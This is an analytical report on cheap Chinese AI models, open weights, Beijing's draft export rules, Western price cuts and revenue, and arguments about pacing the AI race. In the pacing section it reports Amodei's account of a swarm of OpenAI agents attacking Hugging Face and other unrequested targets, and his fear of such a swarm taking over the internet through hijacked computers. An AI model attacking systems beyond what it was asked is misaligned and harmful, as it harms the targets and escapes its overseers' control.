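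A customer also has to count the failures. If each attempt costs *m* for the model and *c* for checking the answer, and succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost of one correct result is

(*m* + *c*) / *p*.

Suppose V4 Flash succeeds 50% of the time and Fable 5 succeeds 90% of the time. These rates are invented to illustrate how much the cost of checking matters.

| Cost of checking one answer | V4 Flash, per correct result | Fable 5, per correct result |
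|---|---|---|
| $0.10 (automatic test) | $0.26 | $3.61 |
| $5 (a few minutes of someone's time) | $10.06 | $9.06 |
| $20 (a specialist's review) | $40.06 | $25.72 |

The two models cost the same when a check costs about $3.90. Below that, V4 Flash is cheaper, so it suits code that a program can test automatically. This may be another reason cheap models do well in China, where lower wages make it cheaper to check a model's work, so employers can put up with more mistakes.

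### What open weights bring a company

A company that publishes its weights gives up some control and potentially a lot of income. In return, it mainly gains users it couldn't otherwise reach. Li Jianian, the entrepreneur in Los Angeles who found GLM-5.2 good enough for most of his work, runs it on a local server, so Zhipu never sees his data and can't cut off his access. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China told The Business Times that American companies had no good competing product for customers who want a cheap model they control themselves.

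Customers who run a model locally can control where their data goes, but they may still distrust the model itself. Luong notes that Chinese models may censor some topics, and that the US standards agency found DeepSeek's models more susceptible to cyber risks than comparable American ones. Developers can fix some of these problems by changing the weights, but they have to find the problems first.

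Customers who run the models on their own chips also ease Chinese providers' shortage of computing capacity. UBS considers capacity the main constraint on these providers, because low prices attract demand that they may not have the chips to meet. If a customer runs Kimi K3 in its own data centre, Moonshot gains a user without using any of its own chips, though it may earn nothing from them.

Outsiders improve open models too. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, compared official open-weight releases with versions that other developers had trained further. In every size class, the best of these versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals on standard reasoning and knowledge tests. The advantage was greatest for small models and shrank as models got larger. A company that publishes a small model can therefore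 expect useful work from strangers, but it will get much less help with a flagship. (Many of these tests are public, so some of the gains may come from practising for the test.)

Chinese companies build on each other's models in the same way. In late 2025, the most downloaded model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, was a video-captioning model that ByteDance made by further training one of Alibaba's.

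Open weights also help a new company become known, which attracts researchers and investors. Luong points to MiniMax, which raised $619 million when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and saw its shares double on the first day. The amount raised was nearly eight times its 2025 revenue. It's hard to say how much open weights contributed to the listing's success, since most of MiniMax's revenue came from apps.

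American export controls may have made openness more attractive. Jin and colleagues counted how often developers copied language-model projects on the code-sharing site GitHub to work on them. Around major American policy announcements, weekly copies rose by 0.143 per project for projects associated with China, about 12 times the rise of 0.012 for American ones. That is still only one extra copy per China-associated project every seven weeks. Other events in those weeks may also have affected the counts, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

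### The two feedback loops

Luong argues that open models strengthen China through two feedback loops. The digital loop begins when a company publishes a model:

1. Developers download it because it's free and they can change it.
2. They adapt it to their own needs and often publish the result.
3. Chinese laboratories learn from these versions and from each other's published methods, and build a better model.
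4. The better model attracts more developers.

By the end of 2025, developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, more than of any Western family.

The physical loop runs through factories, warehouses and robots. A manufacturer adapts a small open model to a job such as spotting faulty parts. The model's work produces data that nobody could collect from the internet. The manufacturer uses that data to train a better version, which can then do harder jobs. Luong's example is a factory in Guangdong where AI checks images from high-definition cameras. The factory cut its repair rate by 20% and saved more than 1 million yuan ($140,000) a year.

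Small models connect the two loops because the digital loop produces them and they are cheap enough to run on a production line. They also don't need the most advanced chips, so Luong thinks American export controls may target the wrong part of the competition.

The digital loop clearly exists, but Chinese companies don't get all the benefit, because American laboratories can download the same models and read the same papers. The number of derivative models also exaggerates how much outsiders contribute, since it can include compressed copies and mixtures of existing models as well as real improvements.

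The physical loop is more doubtful. When a factory runs an open model on its own machines, the data stays there unless the factory chooses to share it with Alibaba. Luong concedes that Chinese law limits the sharing of personal data, and quotes Zhipu's Tang Jie calling China's high-quality data "fragmented and scattered". The government is trying to fix this with data registries and accounting rules that let companies count data as an asset. For now, the evidence that AI helps individual factories is stronger than the evidence that their data improves the models everyone uses.

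### Do downloads become revenue?

Open-weight models mostly don't make money overseas for the companies that develop them. MERICS points out that Chinese developers often can't benefit directly from their overseas traffic, because the platforms that host their models take the profits. A hosting company in another country can download GLM-5.2, charge customers by the token and owe Zhipu nothing, unless the licence requires payment.

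On OpenRouter, a service through which developers can use many companies' models, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens in the month to August 2026 were Chinese. But customers spent more on American models, and Chinese models had the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly 30 types of task, according to The Business Times. A company that charges a tenth to a fifth of a rival's price has to sell five to ten times as many tokens to earn the same revenue, before any hosting company takes its share.

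American patents give another, weaker sign that commercial use lags behind downloads. Jin and colleagues found that inventors often mention American models such as Llama and ChatGPT but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek. They attribute much of this difference to lawyers' caution, since researchers at American companies discuss Chinese models freely in papers. If so, the patents understate how much these companies use Chinese models.

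Downloads are worth more to a company that also rents out computers. A business that tries a free Qwen model may then pay to run it on Alibaba's cloud. Moonshot and DeepSeek have no comparable cloud business, so they have to persuade users to pay them for access even though another host may offer the same model for less.

### The turn towards closed flagships

Chloe Fang, the founder of a company that makes image and video models, told Ngai and Leung that Chinese companies use open source as "a global hook". The companies build a reputation with free models, then release better ones that they keep closed. Alibaba did much the same in November 2026, when it withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max but published those of a small Qwen4 model within three weeks. Anyone who wants Alibaba's best model now has to pay for access.

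Alibaba may have had security reasons as well. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, reported that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had weakened their recent models' ability to attack computer systems. A company that sells access to a model can block suspicious users, but it can't withdraw weights it has already published. In October, the security firm CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

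Not every company has followed Alibaba. Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August after security reviews, and Moonshot promised those of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. ByteDance had always kept most of its models closed. So the companies without a large business outside AI have stayed more open than the richest ones, even though one might expect them to need the money more. They probably also need the attention more.

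### Beijing's draft export rules

In July 2026 the Chinese government was considering limits on foreign access to the country's best models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about the limits and about tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. The same month, Xi Jinping publicly called for more open-source development.

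The plan became public on 16 October, when the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned or restricted exports. They would ban the export of some technologies outright, including certain AI tools for attacking critical infrastructure. For the core technology of the most advanced models, including the weights, companies would need a licence. A model is covered if it meets any one of three tests:

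- its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on certain measures, such as performance, amount of use or training efficiency.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) checked the first two tests against Epoch AI's data. No Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ operations, and the highest total was about a fifth of that. Four had more than 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's Ernie 5.0 and two versions of Qwen3.8. MiniMax's M4 and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, which came out later, also exceed that size. Mixture-of-experts models have many parameters relative to the computing they need, so the size test covers Chinese models that the computing test misses. The ranking test is the vaguest, since the ministries didn't say whose rankings would count.

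The rules depend heavily on how a foreigner accesses the model. The table is based on the ministries' explanations, as reported in Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

| What the company does with a covered model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through a website, app or API (a direct connection for other companies' software) | No control |
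| Shares weights that are already public | No control |
| Exports open-source technology | Licence needed, but possibly automatic |
| Runs the model in its own data centre abroad | Licence needed, but possibly automatic |
| Runs the model on a foreign company's servers | Licence needed |
| Gives the weights privately to a foreign customer | Licence needed |

So the government isn't proposing to stop foreigners from using Chinese AI. Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura said in The Standard's *China's new export curbs draw a line around its AI crown jewels* that China's leaders prefer to keep research and intellectual property at home while companies sell access abroad. He thought the market was already moving that way.

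This arrangement would be awkward for companies whose customers distrust Chinese hosting, because those customers want the model on their own servers or on an American cloud. Zhipu already offers models on Amazon's cloud and might need a licence to put a covered model there. Laboratories that rent advanced chips abroad are also worried, and have asked whether they may still train or run their best models on foreign-owned servers. One person told Reuters that in the worst case a developer might have to keep separate domestic and foreign versions of the same downloadable model.

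It's also unclear what happens when a company publishes a covered model for the first time. Weights that are already public are exempt, which gives companies a reason to release large models before the rules become final, as ChinaTalk pointed out. Once the rules are final, the promised automatic licences could be a formality, or officials could use them to delay releases they don't like.

By 20 November the restrictions were still only a proposal, according to Akin. The ministries had taken comments until the 15th, and a source told Reuters that they would probably adopt the rules by the end of the year and issue guidance later. But one part took effect immediately, so since 16 October companies have had to register before they export any technology on the draft list. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal says this covers licensing a model's weights to foreigners, and stresses that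 registering isn't the same as needing permission. Companies must also register deals that put Chinese technology under foreign ownership. Earlier in the year, Beijing had made Meta unwind its $2 billion-plus purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders.

### Who wants to stay at the trailing edge?

Baidu and Tencent come closest to treating cheap models as a goal in itself. They use AI to improve services that already make money, and those services need reliable models that are cheap to run at enormous scale. Neither company would gain much from selling the world's best model unless its own users noticed the difference. The same is broadly true of Xiaomi, which can put modest models into phones and cars. Meituan fits this pattern less clearly, because it trained a much larger model than food delivery seems to need.

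Alibaba's cheap models probably help pay for its frontier work, because its small open models bring customers to its cloud, which helps fund the large closed ones. In September it said it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, two to four times the size of Qwen4-Max. It would have little reason to build them if it were content to trail the leading labs. ByteDance also does ambitious research but funds it with advertising, so it can use low prices to take customers from its rivals.

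DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu are trying to reach the frontier, but their cheap models don't yet pay for the research. At a gross margin of 30%, Zhipu would need sales of about 7.3 billion yuan, ten times its 2025 revenue, to cover the 2.2 billion it spent on research in 2024. DeepSeek is closer to covering its research costs, if the forecasts Liang gave investors are right. For now, investors pay for most of this research, and the companies use cheap models to help attract that money by showing what they can build and how many people want to use it. MiniMax is in a similar position, except that its apps also bring in money.

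## How have cheap Chinese models changed the Western AI business?

Developers who shop around now use cheap Chinese models for much of their routine work, and these models have probably pushed down the prices of the smaller American ones. The leading American companies are still growing. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% in the quarter when Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max came out, and the company kept signing contracts for more chips.

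### The price cuts of summer 2026

OpenAI made the largest price cut on 30 July 2026, two weeks after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Anthropic had planned to raise the price of Claude Sonnet 5 by 50% in September, but dropped the plan on 10 August. The table lists input prices, then output prices, per million tokens.

| Date (2026) | Change | Old or planned price | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of the family, by 80% | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 |
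| 30 July | OpenAI cuts the mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra by 20% | $2.50 / $15 | $2 / $12 |
| 10 August | Anthropic cancels the rise for Sonnet 5 | $3 / $15 | $2 / $10 |
| 21 August | OpenAI cuts its flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 / $30 | $4 / $20 |

OpenAI didn't mention China when it announced its July price cuts. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes them to efficiency. The company had Sol rewrite some of the low-level code that runs the models, which lowered serving costs by 20%, and Sol's experiments made text generation over 15% more efficient. Together these gains would reduce costs by about 30%, enough to cover Terra's price cut but not Luna's.

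OpenAI may have made other savings that it didn't quantify. But it had launched GPT-5.6 only three weeks earlier, and as Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) pointed out, companies often wait months before lowering a new model's price. OpenAI must have known roughly what Luna cost to run when it set the first price. It also didn't change Sol's price that day, and made its deepest cut at the cheap end of the market, where Chinese models are strongest. At $1.20 per million output tokens, Luna costs about a quarter as much as Zhipu's GLM-5.2.

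Prices were already falling fast, so some of the cut would have come anyway. Morningstar, an investment research company, estimates that the price of processing a given amount of text at the same level of performance fell by 97% between the end of 2024 and October 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. That is a fall of about 85% a year. OpenAI says Luna does the work of the previous year's frontier models for about 6% of the cost per task. At Luna's original price the figure would have been about 30%, so the cut took it from well behind the trend to well ahead of it. The comparison is rough, and because the trend includes Chinese prices, it doesn't show what would have happened without them.

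Anthropic's decision to cancel Sonnet 5's planned price rise is harder to attribute to China. The company gave no reason and didn't answer questions from The Stack, which covered the decision in *Anthropic follows OpenAI with frontier model price cuts*. At the planned $15, Sonnet 5's output would have cost more than Terra's new price of $12, while at $10 it costs less. Anthropic therefore had a good reason to cancel the rise even without Chinese competition. The Sol cut looks more like a commercial decision than a saving passed on to customers, because AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) calls it promotional and guarantees it only until 21 November. OpenAI could have been aiming it at Anthropic, at Chinese companies or at both.

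Customers had also begun to object to their bills before the summer releases. By June, Amazon, Cisco, Uber, Walmart and Meta had capped their employees' AI use or steered them to cheaper models, according to NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek To MiniMax*. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that one consultant's client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. Chinese models gave such customers an alternative, which made their complaints harder to ignore.

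Of these changes, the Luna cut is the most likely to have been a response to Chinese competition. Terra's cut would probably have happened anyway. The price gap has also been narrowing because DeepSeek significantly raised prices for its latest flagship models in mid-August, according to Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*.

### American users and American open models

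Some American start-ups have switched completely to Chinese models. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* reports that Lindy moved all of its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, which its chief executive, Flo Crivello, says saves millions of dollars. Others use cheap models only for easy work. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, one investor predicted that open models would eventually handle 95% of business queries and leave the other 5% to OpenAI and Anthropic.

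Customers keep much of the benefit of cheap Chinese models. In *Are the US’ AI models better than China’s?*, Jeffrey Wu (2026) contrasts this with China's solar panels and batteries, where the supply chain stayed in China and Chinese companies kept learning from it.

American developers have released more open-weight models too. Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, published its first in the same week as Kimi K3, too soon to have been a reaction to it. Meta has released a new open model, and Nvidia is expanding its Nemotron family. Rolfes, an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, says Nvidia can offer strong models at low cost because it mainly wants to sell chips. By November, Nemotron 3 Ultra was among the nine most-used models on OpenRouter. Anthropic would therefore face some low-price competition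 even without Chinese models.

### Usage against spending

Chinese models lead on OpenRouter in usage but not in spending. The figures for open models on Vercel, another platform for developers, are similar.

| Platform and period (2026) | Usage | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, August | Eight of the ten most-used models were Chinese | Chinese models led in seven of nearly 30 task categories |
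| Vercel, August | Open models processed over half of the text, up from 13% in April | Anthropic received nearly two-thirds |
| OpenRouter, 16–22 November | Six of the nine most-used models were Chinese | In the category with the most spending, Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 10.1% |

The November spending figures come from *Los LLM chinos extienden su ventaja en el uso de API* (2026), a Spanish-language report on the state-run site China.org.cn. They understate how much Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was used relative to Opus 5.5, because Kimi costs about half as much. The two models probably did similar amounts of work in that category, which covers running programs.

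In the same week, the six leading Chinese models processed 111 trillion tokens and the three leading American ones 19 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). These figures leave out every model below ninth place, which together processed about 80 trillion. Earlier weekly reports also seem to leave out lower-ranked models. In one October week, reported Chinese usage jumped by 51% while the platform's total rose by less than 4%, probably because more Chinese models had entered the top group.

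A year earlier, the whole platform handled 7 trillion tokens a week. The three American models together now process more than twice that. Chinese models have therefore taken on most of the new work on OpenRouter, while American models still do at least as much work as before.

OpenRouter's traffic is also a skewed sample. It excludes companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic or through a cloud provider, as well as people who use chatbot apps. Developers use OpenRouter largely because it makes switching models easy, so they probably care more about price than most customers do. But the sample also excludes businesses that run Qwen on their own servers, which understates the use of Chinese models.

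The platform is small in money terms. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) estimates that its annualized revenue was $140 million in July, from a fee of about 5%, which implies that customers were spending around $2.8 billion a year through it. Anthropic alone had annualized revenue of $68 billion that quarter. Sacra also estimates that OpenRouter's income per token has fallen by about 60% as customers moved to cheaper models.

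### Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the September quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the June quarter of 2026 and $17.0 billion in the next quarter (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate*). Over the same year, the number of customers paying at least $100,000 rose from over 950 to over 11,900. Most of what these customers buy probably doesn't go through OpenRouter.

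Anthropic's growth slowed from 145% in the June quarter to 47% in the next, just as the strongest Chinese models appeared. But the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to customers' dislike of several Opus models, to Claude Fable's awkward rules on data retention, and to OpenAI's impressive Astra. Some customers may still have left for Chinese models, though the loss would have to be small next to the $5.4 billion that Anthropic added in the quarter.

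Anthropic's growth didn't slow further in October. Its run rate, which projects a year's revenue from about a month of sales, rose about 14% that month to $81 billion, about the same pace as 47% a quarter. Anthropic warned investors that this growth would slow, possibly sharply.

OpenAI doesn't publish accounts, but PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* put its run rate near $50 billion in October, and some press estimates that autumn were much higher. The article also says OpenAI earned nearly three times as much as Anthropic in 2025, which implies that OpenAI's revenue that year was less than $17 billion. Even on the lower estimate, OpenAI's October run rate was about three times its 2025 revenue.

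Lower prices could reduce profits before they reduce revenue. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the September quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the previous one. On the company's adjusted measure, which leaves out some costs, it made a profit of $2.5 billion. Many things besides prices affect these figures, so they are weak evidence about whether lower prices have reduced profits.

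### When the better model is worth its price

A buyer who can't check every answer has to weigh the price of the model against the cost of its mistakes. If a task costs *m*, the model succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure costs *F*, the expected cost of a task is

*m* + (1 − *p*) × *F*.

Take Artificial Analysis's figures of $3.15 a task for Claude Fable 5 and $0.03 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and suppose that Fable 5 succeeds 90% of the time and V4 Flash 70%. These rates are hypothetical. The two models cost the same when

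3.15 + 0.10*F* = 0.03 + 0.30*F*, so *F* = 3.12 / 0.20 = $15.60.

Over 100 tasks, Fable 5 costs $312 more and avoids 20 failures, or $15.60 per failure avoided. It is the better buy only if each failure costs the buyer more than that.

| Example of a failure | Assumed cost | V4 Flash, expected cost per task | Fable 5, expected cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A support message gets the wrong label | $0.50 | $0.18 | $3.20 |
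| An employee rewrites a poor summary | $5 | $1.53 | $3.65 |
| Break-even | $15.60 | $4.71 | $4.71 |
| A programmer spends an hour finding a bug | $40 | $12.03 | $7.15 |
| A wrong figure goes into a contract | $1,000 | $300.03 | $103.15 |

Cheap models are mostly suited to sorting messages, extracting data and writing first drafts, and expensive ones to changing live software, preparing legal and financial documents, and doing research that other people will rely on. Cheap models suit more work where wages are lower, because $15.60 pays for about 23 minutes of a worker's time at $80,000 a year but more than an hour and a half at $20,000.

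The break-even point also depends on the gap between the models' success rates. If V4 Flash succeeded 85% of the time, a failure would have to cost more than $62.40 before Fable 5 was worth buying. If Anthropic halved Fable 5's price and the success rates stayed at 90% and 70%, the break-even point would fall to about $7.70, so Anthropic would win back moderately important work.

Long jobs for AI agents increase both the price difference and the risk of failure. If a job consists of four such tasks and all four have to succeed, Fable 5 would complete 66% of these jobs and V4 Flash 24%. The price difference quadruples to $12.48, but the break-even point only about doubles, to $30 for the whole job.

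Buyers can do better still by using both models if they have a cheap way to spot failures, such as an automatic software test. V4 Flash would attempt 100 tasks for $3 and complete 70. Fable 5 would then attempt the other 30 for $94.50. If Fable 5 fails only on tasks that V4 Flash also fails, the buyer gets the same 90 successes as from Fable 5 alone, for $97.50 instead of $315. Anthropic would lose 70% of the revenue even though the buyer still needed its model. OpenAI recommends a similar division of labour between its own models, with Sol planning a coding job and Luna doing the routine parts, so all the revenue stays with OpenAI.

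Anthropic's most expensive model, Fable 5, accounts for only a small share of its customers' spending. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes July billing data from companies that use Ramp's payment cards. Fable 5 made up 8% of their spending on Anthropic's models, compared with 28% for Opus 4.8.

### Will the leaders keep investing?

Cheap Chinese models could weaken the case for spending on frontier models, because a new model can earn a premium only until a much cheaper one matches it. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to develop and earns an extra $500 million a month until then. It breaks even if competitors take six months to catch up, but loses $1 billion if they take four. According to The Business Times, Kyle Chan of Brookings told the newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that Washington worries strong open Chinese models could make it harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their enormous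 investments.

Anthropic's prospectus partly supports this prediction. The company warns that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow", and over 80% of its revenue in its latest reported quarter came from models less than six months old. This suggests that older models lose their value quickly, although customers upgrading from one Claude model to the next would also produce a high percentage.

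PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, argues that the premium can outlast the technical lead. It estimates that benchmark leads have a half-life of six to 12 months. The cost of switching doesn't fade in the same way, it says, because large companies have built Claude Code into their software testing and compliance systems. That is plausible for a bank, but Lindy's move to DeepSeek suggests that it is less true of start-ups.

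The opposite prediction is that cheap followers will make the leaders move faster. If last year's capability is worth almost nothing, a lab can charge a high price only for something newer. It might also reserve its best models for selected customers so that rivals can't learn from the models' answers. thezvi reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's plan depends on using AI to speed up its own research, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Those rivals include OpenAI and Google as well as the Chinese labs.

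So far, spending fits the second prediction better. In November, Anthropic reported $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and expected to incur about half by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). These include agreements with SpaceXAI worth up to $120.5 billion, signed or amended between May and October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Anthropic was evidently still buying after the summer's Chinese releases. But it has to pay for much of this whatever happens to its prices, so high spending in 2027 won't show that the investment still makes sense.

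Investors became somewhat more cautious. The valuation they discussed for Anthropic fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion in October, after its growth slowed. OpenAI plans to wait until 2027 to sell shares so it can see how the market receives Anthropic, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Neither change has yet led to a reported cut in spending on computing.

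Release decisions provide less support for the second prediction. OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, but the company said in an announcement quoted by Willison that the US government had requested this. Axios' *Anthropic debuts Sonnet 5 for everyday work* (2026) reported that the government also asked Anthropic to take down top models over security concerns. These restrictions temporarily kept strong models from most customers, but Chinese competition wasn't the stated reason.

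It is also unclear whether the leading Western labs have sped up because of China. Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July and Opus 5.5 about two months later, but it had already released Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5 between February and July, so it was working at much the same pace before Kimi K3 came out.

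## Does Chinese competition make it harder for Western labs to slow down?

Chinese competition limits how long the leading American labs can slow down before someone overtakes them. They could probably slow down for longer than the Chinese labs' measured lag of four to seven months suggests, because Chinese labs get a good part of their progress from American ones and would slow down too. The pressure to hurry comes mostly from other American companies.

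### Amodei's case for pacing

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for pacing, which means slowing frontier development so that safety work can keep up. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers.

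He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not anyone else did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because competition law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of possible agreement with China in his plan, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

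China matters most to the second step. In a passage Qian quotes, Amodei writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because if they slow down more than that, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will pull ahead. He therefore wants the largest possible lead, and he supports chip controls and measures against distillation.

The New Indian Express complains that Amodei asks the US to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. These aims are compatible if the lead gives the US time to slow down. But Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, and a lead of four to seven months would allow a delay of only that length. He needs a longer lead, slower Chinese progress or an agreement with Beijing.

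In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined legislation that would include "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. He still opposed a complete pause, partly because he didn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

### Qian's reply

Zilan Qian argued in December that no lead ever seems large enough. On a trip to Washington, several people told her that stricter controls would put the US further ahead and make it more comfortable limiting the pace of development. She asked how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. If the answer is always "further", she says, people can use China to oppose any such limit. Bauschard (2026) had raised similar questions in September in *The Race to What?*, asking which capabilities the US should lead in, for how long, and how a slightly better model turns into military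 domination.

Qian examines several of the supposed Chinese advantages that lead people to discount the test results.

Qian concludes that a brain drain wouldn't change frontier progress during a slowdown, which seems right over a year or two. Of every 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025, and DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. However, the retention figure leaves out graduates who never moved to America. DeepSeek's small staff is also only partly reassuring, because the company has stayed within months of the frontier with so few people.

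China's abundant electricity doesn't help labs that lack the chips to use it, and industry uses almost two-thirds of it anyway. This is her strongest point, at least until Chinese factories can make many more advanced chips.

**Data.** Chinese makes up about 1.1% of web content, and platforms such as WeChat block other companies' crawlers, so labs in both countries start with largely the same, mostly Western, web data. The later stages of training need specialised examples and practice tasks. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that these stages took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026. Surveillance records don't help much with these stages, so her argument stands. But Chinese labs can partly work around this weakness by copying American models to get some specialised data.

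China may be better at getting AI adopted, by selling cheap models, spreading open weights and putting AI into factories. Qian thinks much of this has little to do with frontier progress, and the evidence supports her, since heavy use of Chinese models on OpenRouter hasn't closed the capability gap. Factories and robots still matter for economic and military power. But a slowdown would restrict AI development rather than use, so American companies could keep adopting AI while the labs slowed down.

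Qian is less convincing when she treats the question as mainly psychological. Nobody in Washington gave her a number, but we can at least estimate how large a lead a given slowdown requires.

### Why close rivals cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first AI. It assumes the first AI will be so powerful that each team wants to finish first, even if it has to skimp on safety. In the model, disaster becomes more likely when there are more teams and more enmity between them, especially if taking risks matters more than skill for winning. More surprisingly, disaster also becomes more likely when the teams know more about each other.

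A simple version with two teams shows why a close rival is dangerous. Each team has a fixed level of skill and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. The team with the higher skill minus safety finishes first. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if its rival wins safely, so *e* measures how much it minds losing. The leader's advantage in skill is *d*.

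If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can win only by choosing less than *s* − *d*, which gives it an expected score of almost *s* − *d*. If it accepts defeat, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). It will cut safety and overtake whenever

*s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* > *d* / *e*.

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of at most *d* / *e*. If *d* is 0.2 and *e* is 0.5, the maximum is 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. Doubling the lead or halving *e* raises the maximum to 0.8. In this model a lead is large enough for full safety once *d* equals *e*, which partly answers Qian. Politicians can also make racing more dangerous just by raising the stakes. Donald Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter".

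Many people think of the race as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates this with scores of 3 each if neither country races and 2 each if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, so each does better by racing whatever the other does. The two philosophers reject this view because racing also increases the risk of war, misuse and losing control of AI, which would harm the winner too. If the extra risk lowers a racing country's score by 1.5, a lone racer gets 2.5, less than the 3 it would get if neither raced. Each country would then want to hold back if it trusted the other to do the same.

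A column in The New Indian Express describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models another possible outcome, in which the leader pauses and the laggard sprints. In that model, the laggard stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply doesn't stop it. The column therefore criticises Amodei for spending three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. This criticism of his emphasis is fair, though a laggard with fewer chips would presumably sprint more slowly.

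### What changes when the rival is a follower

These models of the race treat the teams as independent, but Chinese labs train their models on the outputs of American ones and use American research as a guide. If the leader slows down, Chinese labs have less to copy.

Suppose the leader is 6 months ahead and both sides have been advancing at the same speed. The leader now slows to a fraction *v* of its old speed. A share *c* of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader, and that part slows down equally. The rest continues at full speed, so the follower's speed is (1 − *c*) + *cv*. The gap closes at a rate of (1 − *c*)(1 − *v*), and the follower catches up after

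6 / [(1 − *c*)(1 − *v*)] months.

When the leader slows to half speed, the follower catches up in 12 months if it copies nothing, but takes 24 months if half its progress comes from copying.

| Share of progress from copying | Caught in, leader at three-quarters speed | Caught in, leader at half speed | Delay the leader can afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| A quarter | 32 months | 16 months | 8 months |
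| Half | 48 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| Three-quarters | 96 months | 48 months | 24 months |

The last column shows how much later the leader would reach a given capability by slowing down until the follower catches up than by going at full speed. This delay is the same however sharply the leader slows down. With a 6-month lead, Amodei could have his extra year or two if between half and three-quarters of Chinese progress came from copying.

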